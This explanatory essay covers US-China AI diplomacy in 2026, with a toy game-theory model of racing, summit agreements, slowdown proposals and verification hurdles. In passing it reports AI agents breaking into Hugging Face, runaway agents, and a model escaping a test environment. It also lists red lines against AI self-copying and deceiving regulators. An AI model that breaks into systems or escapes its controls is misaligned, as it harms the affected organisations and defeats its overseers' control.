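Arvenia gains 3 by pressing on and loses 2 on average from the risk this adds (10 percent of 20). It therefore does better by pressing on whatever Bostria does, and Bostria faces the same choice. So both press on, and each gains 3 but loses 4 on average from the two added risks, ending at minus 1. If both had held back, each would have ended at zero.

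The two countries need an agreement only if L is between 15 and 30. Above 30, a country loses more from the risk it adds than the 3 it gains by pressing on, so it would hold back even without an agreement. Below 15, both countries are better off even when both press on, so they have nothing to negotiate. Between the two, each country gains by pressing on, but both end up worse off if both do.

However, each country acts on what it believes L to be, so beliefs about the size of the risk matter as much as trust. If Arvenia believes L is 20 and Bostria believes it is 10, Bostria expects to be 1 better off when both press on, so it will refuse a treaty even if it trusts Arvenia completely. If both believed L was 40, they could both hold back even if they distrusted each other thoroughly.

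The model omits a lot, including companies, which make many of the decisions. Real countries can also make AI safer while they press on, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what the other did before. The most important omission is probably rivalry. If a country that held back while the other pressed on also lost 2 by falling behind, it would press on whenever its rival did, until L passed 50.

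### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI before Trump returned to office, and the two governments agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues recount in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for the autumn as the first AI dialogue between the countries under Trump.

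Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue, "exchange views on risks and benefits", and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The United States and China didn't quite agree on what to call their AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides would use Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout.

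A more serious gap, as Berkowitz points out, is that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

A working channel between Washington and Beijing could be valuable. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese platform instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American computers and might well have assumed that the American government was behind it. American officials could have called quickly to explain that it was an accident, but they would have had to know about the attack and be willing to admit it, and Chinese officials would have had to believe them.

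Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview, one in which humans would be involved in "any military decisions" and a narrower one in which a human would be involved before either country launched a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target might violate only the broader version.

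China's written account contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention any agreement on military AI, or the September dialogue and channel. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

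An unwritten understanding can still influence what generals ask for, but neither side can cite a text if the other breaks it, and the two men may remember it differently. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Wider groups

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

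The alerts could still be useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the best-known incidents of the summer. A hospital in Lyon would benefit from an early warning about a runaway AI agent whether or not the US government had signed an agreement.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe AI, but such resolutions don't bind anyone, and the United States and China can each veto a binding one in the Security Council. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation. A voluntary framework within a year is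 possible, but one with inspectors would need at least one of the two powers to change its position.

China has proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025 and suggested basing it in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

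Chinese leaders present the organisation as a way to share AI's benefits and give poorer countries a say in the rules. That will appeal to a government such as Zambia's, which has more immediate use for training and cheap models than for a threshold that defines when another country's frontier model is too dangerous. It could also win China customers and allies, as the American export programme is supposed to do for the United States. But neither a Beijing-led organisation nor a call from Paris can limit the most capable models unless the home governments of the companies that build them take part.

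### The proposal to slow down

The strongest pressure for restraint has come from people who build AI. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

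Amodei opposes a general pause. His November plan would require testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He proposes the wait because AI now does a growing share of AI research. If each model immediately starts work on its successor, a fault could pass from one to the next before anyone finds it.

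An American law imposing a 90-day wait would leave Chinese laboratories free to carry on in the meantime. Estimates of how far behind they are vary widely. A single wait could use up about three-quarters of the American lead if that lead is four months, but a quarter or less if it is at least a year, as Liang Wenfeng says. Chinese developers would gain less than this if they learn partly from American models, because those models would also be delayed.

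Beijing dismissed the American appeals as "fearmongering". Its suspicion is understandable, because if every country stopped where it is, the United States would keep its lead. American chip controls, which Amodei has long supported, would presumably stay in place too. To an official in Beijing, the proposal can look like an attempt to preserve the American lead while still holding China back. Chinese state media and commentators were already suspicious of the September talks. Asia Times reports that they argued Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they predicted more controls on Chinese AI.

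China's government also expects AI to supply growth that its shrinking workforce can't, so a delay would slow its economy even if every country accepted it. Beijing still wants to discuss the risks, but without agreeing to slow AI development. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports Beijing's support for the dialogue, and Xi has raised human control at both autumn meetings.

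Trump objects to regulation itself. In Shenzhen, he warned that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He has also said that beating China matters most in the AI race, and has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Bessent argued for speed on security grounds, saying that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a big company would be shaping rules to suit itself.

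There is a reasonable case for this. American companies build most of the best models, so limits on frontier models would mainly affect those companies. The US government might also find it harder to cheat than China's would, because it can be sued and faces a free press.

Beijing fears that slowing AI development would preserve the American lead, while Washington fears that it would destroy that lead. Both could be right, because they have different slowdowns in mind. A slowdown that binds both countries tends to preserve the lead, while one that binds only American companies tends to shrink it.

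In terms of the invented example, Trump talks like a leader who puts L below 15. Xi's appeals for coordination fit a value between 15 and 30, but they are weak evidence of what he believes, because a country that is behind has good reason to recommend coordination even if it thinks the danger is small.

### What stands in the way

Verification is hard, and the less the two sides fear the danger, the more reliable it has to be. Suppose Arvenia and Bostria have agreed to hold back, and L is 20. If Arvenia secretly presses on, it gains 1 if Bostria never finds out, but loses 1 if Bostria finds out and presses on too. Arvenia therefore has no incentive to cheat once the chance of getting caught passes 50 percent. That threshold falls to 7 percent when L is 28 and rises to about 88 percent when L is 16. Two governments that think the danger is only moderate therefore need very reliable inspection,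 which makes their agreement the hardest to reach.

Remote inspection has serious limits. When Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger data centre, its highest estimate was almost four times its lowest. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a method that would reveal more. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the developer's records of its training. They would also have to track who owned large numbers of chips, so nobody could train a model on hidden ones.

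Mutual monitoring would be hard for the United States and China to arrange. China increasingly makes its own chips, and it distrusts monitoring features in American ones. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. American companies would probably be just as reluctant to give Chinese inspectors access to their servers.

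Export controls add to the distrust. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, Straits Times, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and controls stayed unresolved at the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

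Washington can impose chip controls without Beijing's consent, which is an advantage over a treaty. It could also bargain with them by offering more chips in return for verified limits on how China uses them. But the offer would be worth less every year as Huawei improved, and Bessent says China has placed few orders for the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy.

Secrecy hinders even modest cooperation, because a useful warning often reveals how to cause the harm it describes. If a Chinese laboratory told its American counterparts exactly how a model had escaped from a test environment, they could fix their own test environments, but they could also use the method against Chinese systems. Governments also don't always have the facts to share. Companies usually notice an incident first, and concerns about legal liability, investors and competitors may discourage them from reporting it.

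Finally, armed forces want AI because it works, and the American military is already bringing it onto classified networks. It is hard to give up a weapon that a rival may keep, especially when software can hide whether the rival has kept it. Two drones that look identical might follow different rules, with one waiting for an officer's approval and the other not. Even when approval is required, an officer who approves a target every ten seconds has little time to make each decision.

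### Where rivals might cooperate at low risk

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which China and the United States already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing AI. They then rated how closely the two countries' views matched.

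| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
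| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing; liability; pilot schemes |

American and Chinese officials agree most where the stakes are fairly low. Both want a product to do what its maker promises, and neither loses an advantage by saying so. Some of the overlap also means little for cooperation, since two governments can both favour consulting companies and academics without having anything to agree on with each other.

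Dangerous capabilities are a harder case. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical weapons, for example, but a Chinese state think tank tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, to check whether a model would say something forbidden. In the American documents, the question was how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. The two countries could both report that they test for chemical risks and learn little from each other's results.

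Siddiqui and colleagues recommend matching each subject to a suitable forum. Officials would discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and how to keep dangerous models away from non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle reliability and robustness in commercial products. Companies would work together on marking AI-generated content. Newer ideas would go to "Track II" talks, in which scientists and other private citizens meet without speaking for their governments. One such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has already listed red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators.

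The study has limits. Two of the researchers rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team didn't measure how consistently its members coded the passages. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that an area of agreement isn't necessarily the most valuable one to discuss.

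The positions have also changed since 2024, when American documents had much more about AI evading human control than Chinese ones did. China's safety framework now covers the subject at length and Xi raises it with Trump, while the American AI Action Plan leaves it out. The two sides have partly swapped positions, so they may agree on no more than they did before.

Sharing an interest also doesn't make it safe for governments to work on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint research in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. Research on making models more controllable could fail this test, because a more controllable model is often more useful, including to an army. The paper finds verification methods and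 shared protocols more suitable for cooperation.

Verification is a promising area for cooperation because both sides need to trust the result. Chinese officials would suspect a backdoor in an inspection system designed only by American engineers. If engineers from both countries built the system and tried to defeat it, each government would have its own reasons to trust the findings. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while they kept thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

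Shared protocols would require even smaller concessions, since neither country would have to slow down or open a data centre to inspectors. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, who answers when the other side calls, and how soon one side must tell the other that an agent has escaped. The incident channel they announced in September is of little use without such an agreement.
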